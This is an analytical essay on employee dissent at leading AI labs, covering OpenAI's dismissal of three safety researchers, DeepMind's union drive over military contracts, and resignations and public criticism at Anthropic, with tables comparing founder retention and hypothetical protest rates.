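OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it didn't publish the details. In a later statement, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

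The three responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking information for a September news article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose reasoning is reportedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They write that the article undermined their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for models like Astra. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

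| Person | Reason given by OpenAI, according to the person dismissed | The person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for such an investigation |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | None that he has made public in detail | He had removed sensitive details from what he shared, and senior people knew about his work |

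Both sides could be telling the truth about most of this. An investigator who talks to outside auditors every day may break a written rule that nobody had enforced before, and a company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to start enforcing it. Outsiders can't judge whether this happened, because OpenAI hasn't said which rules the three broke. It may be protecting confidential information or the privacy of the people involved. But Korbak and colleagues make a point that holds even if they did break the rules. If behaviour that seemed normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, everyone else has to guess what is allowed, and cautious people will avoid anything that might not be.

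OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before, firing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that managers had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Wang seems to have had such cases in mind when she wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

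The three asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to keep auditors out, and so far it hasn't. In November it announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its work from inside, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It is harder to tell whether the three were right that colleagues had become afraid to speak, because people with that fear are unlikely to say so publicly.

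At OpenAI, 394 of the company's 8,000 employees, or about 5%, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about controlling the speed of AI development. Almost the same share of DeepMind's employees signed a letter against military contracts in 2024.

### DeepMind's letter and its union

Mustafa Suleyman was the DeepMind founder most closely associated with its ethics work. In 2019 the lab put him on leave, and later that year he moved to a policy job at Google. News reports later said the leave followed complaints about how he managed people, and he has acknowledged that he was too demanding. He left Google in 2022 to start a company and joined Microsoft in 2024. His departure from DeepMind removed a founder who had pushed for outside oversight, so although it wasn't a protest, it may have affected the mission more than many resignations on principle.

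The staff who signed the 2024 letter asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using its technology through Google's cloud business, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. At a staff meeting in June, an executive said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. In August, TIME reported that the leaders had done none of the things the letter asked for. Four employees told TIME that they were growing frustrated.

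After Google dropped its list of forbidden applications in February 2025, some staff turned to the Communication Workers Union. About 300 people in London had sought to join by April, according to the Financial Times. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give up its two limits on military use. More than 300 Google employees and 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to defend the same limits. Google and OpenAI then agreed to terms that allowed any lawful use.

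Google's agreement with the Pentagon led the union campaign to go public. In May, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Two weeks later the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediator (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks went badly, and a union official complained that management had left them to the human resources department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). DeepMind says it acted in good faith throughout and listened to staff both for and against the union.

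On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, for a ballot. According to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Google had agreed ten days earlier to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new law on workplace access. By 1 December staff expected a vote soon but had no date. Bot Mutiny puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200.

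The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on systems that automate killing. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holiday. That is the normal scope of compulsory recognition in Britain, so staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to negotiate over work for the Pentagon. They would have other leverage, because the lab would struggle to replace its researchers. Employees also told Steinhorn, whose newsletter is openly sympathetic to the union, that management has been reluctant to push too hard. A union also changes the choice Hirschman described between leaving and objecting, because staff have less reason to leave if they can object together.

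Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, supported the union but resigned in October 2026. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on managing electricity grids more efficiently. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud and AI contract with Israel. The day after Google announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. She told colleagues in a resignation letter that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm. Several tech workers, including some who had recently resigned from DeepMind, spoke to the BBC about the same dispute, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

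Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts, but researchers are still asking for changes to the old ones. An employee bound by such a clause could not be sure she was free to speak.

### Anthropic and its former allies

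Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on training models at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and spent three years in total at the two companies. He wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

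According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that Anthropic's safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, and that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He didn't accuse Anthropic of faking its concern for safety, but his argument directly attacks the founders' case for the company, because it accepts the danger and rejects the claim that careful people at the front of the field reduce it.

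He then left the industry. A dissenter at OpenAI could move to Anthropic and tell herself she was still serving the same purpose, but someone who decides that Anthropic is too reckless has no obviously more careful lab of the same kind to join. Hirschman's theory predicts that people with no good alternative will complain more before they leave, and Anthropic's staff seem unusually willing to complain.

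The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on the way to one. A second current employee also publicly agreed with Coxon.

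This is good evidence that people at Anthropic can speak frankly, but it is less clear that their frankness changes anything. If Hubinger can say that the company has no plan and everyone goes back to work, he may have become its Mr. Stop-the-Bombing, a dissenter whose objections are tolerated and ignored. Anthropic's November delay is roughly what someone with his worries would want, but nobody outside the company knows whether internal criticism contributed to it.

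Other departures from Anthropic have been more ambiguous. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a public letter that the world was "in peril" from several crises at once. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at the company and elsewhere, and that he hoped to study poetry. He made no specific accusation, so journalists could easily present the letter as a warning about Anthropic, while a colleague could read it as a personal decision to live differently. The argument in Zarkesh's letter, that sincere people were rationalising, gives colleagues much more to answer.

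In the months before Anthropic's shares went on sale, several prominent people in AI safety also publicly broke with the company. Nolan writes that for most of its history Anthropic had counted safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies, and many early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find how to do the most good. Steven Adler, who now runs an organisation that sets safety standards, says the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the first day of trading, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on the work that Amodei says makes slowing down urgent.

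Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained "true to our vision" of building AI that puts safety and people first while bringing humanity the greatest benefit. The reply doesn't address the critics' argument that a company can be true to that vision and still make the world more dangerous by racing. Adler is reporting what researchers he knows believe, and they are probably more likely than other researchers to share his view. Nobody has published a survey of the field.

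The split could weaken belief inside Anthropic even if the company is right. People who worry about AI used to be its natural recruits. If the most worried of them now refuse to apply, the share of believers among new staff falls, however good the culture interview is. Employees also used to take criticism from friends and former colleagues in this group seriously, but it is easier to dismiss when it comes from protesters rather than allies.

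### How many founders remain

When founders leave, a lab loses people who can explain with authority what it was originally for. OpenAI's launch announcement named eleven people as founders or chairs, and Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba seem to be the only three still there in late 2026. DeepMind still has Hassabis and Legg. Nobody has reported that any of Anthropic's seven founders has left.

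| Lab | Founders | Still there in late 2026 | Still there about six years after founding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because Anthropic is much younger than the other two. DeepMind had also kept all its founders at Anthropic's present age, so Anthropic's record is impressive only in comparison with OpenAI's. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI as a group, so they had tested their agreement before they started the company, whereas most of OpenAI's founders had never worked together.

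The eight who left OpenAI had different reasons, and it would be a mistake to count them all as defectors from the mission. Musk left after losing an argument over control, and Sutskever left six months after the failed attempt to remove Altman. John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, but said this was not because OpenAI had failed to support such work. He left Anthropic within a year. Durk Kingma also joined Anthropic, but six years after leaving OpenAI. Several others took other jobs in the first few years.

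A founder who stays doesn't necessarily preserve the mission. Altman and Brockman stayed while OpenAI changed its structure, its definition of AGI and much of its Charter's meaning. Hassabis stayed and defended the removal of a ban he had once insisted on. Keeping the same leaders makes it easier for a lab to keep its purpose, but also easier to change it without opposition, because staff trust the people who wrote it.

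### What a resignation says about the lab

A resignation on principle doesn't necessarily mean that the lab has abandoned its mission. Coxon and Liguori cared about the mission, but by the time they left, both had stopped thinking that humanity was better off with their lab building AI. Their departures don't show that their labs had changed, or that colleagues who stayed had stopped believing in the mission.

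Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He explicitly rejected the idea that his departure was evidence against Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

A lab's size also affects how much an outsider can infer from a resignation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a thousand resigns on principle each year at a lab that is faithful to its mission, and five in a thousand at a lab that has abandoned it. With 5,000 staff, the faithful lab can expect five such resignations a year and has a 99% chance of at least one. A single resignation is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of lab it is. Twenty-five in a year would be strong evidence, but an outsider would have to know about all of them,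 and most people leave without posting about it.

A lab with no public protests isn't necessarily healthier than one with many, because the number of protests depends both on how many people have a serious objection and on how many of them dare to voice it, as in these hypothetical labs of 5,000 people.

| Invented lab | Staff with a serious objection | Share who go public | Public protests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
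| Faithful and open | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Drifting and fearful | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Drifting and very fearful | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Indifferent to the mission | 10 | 50% | 5 |

OpenAI has had the most public protests over safety, and DeepMind had hardly any protests of any kind before 2024. DeepMind's staff may have been content, resolved their objections in private, cared mainly about science, or taken their contracts seriously. The lifelong ban on criticism makes fear a more plausible explanation than it used to be. Private success is also possible, since OpenAI's argument with Brockman in June was a successful protest that outsiders didn't read about until October.

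Staff also protest most readily over issues on which their lab once made clear promises. DeepMind's employees have organised over weapons, where the company had a written list of limits, but hardly at all over the risk of extinction, although Legg once called AI his number one risk for the century. Bot Mutiny quotes one employee, who told a reporter that when they joined "we really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines". A lab that had never promised anything specific might have fewer protests for that reason alone.

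One way to tell a healthy culture from a silent one is to look at what happens to people after they object. Hubinger still had his job after agreeing with Coxon, while a security guard walked Korbak out of OpenAI's building. The cases aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI accuses Korbak of mishandling information and nobody accuses Hubinger of that. Even so, colleagues will act on what they think happened.

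In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking labs to let staff warn the public about risks. Of the five who still worked at one of the labs, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name and explained that he had nothing in particular to warn about. If only employees without complaints feel free to speak, public statements will make a lab look healthier than it is.

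An anonymous survey would reveal much more, especially if a lab asked the same question every year and compared the answers with what people say in meetings. The labs do survey their staff, but none has published an answer to whether employees think it serves its mission. The ballot at DeepMind may be the closest thing to such a survey, because it would be secret and would count people who would never resign or sign a letter. The organisers hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote. At 50% turnout, a narrow win would take about 300 votes. Some of those votes would be about pay or job security, and some opponents of military work may dislike unions. Even so, the vote would give outsiders their first count of discontent at a leading AI lab that didn't depend on employees being willing to be named.
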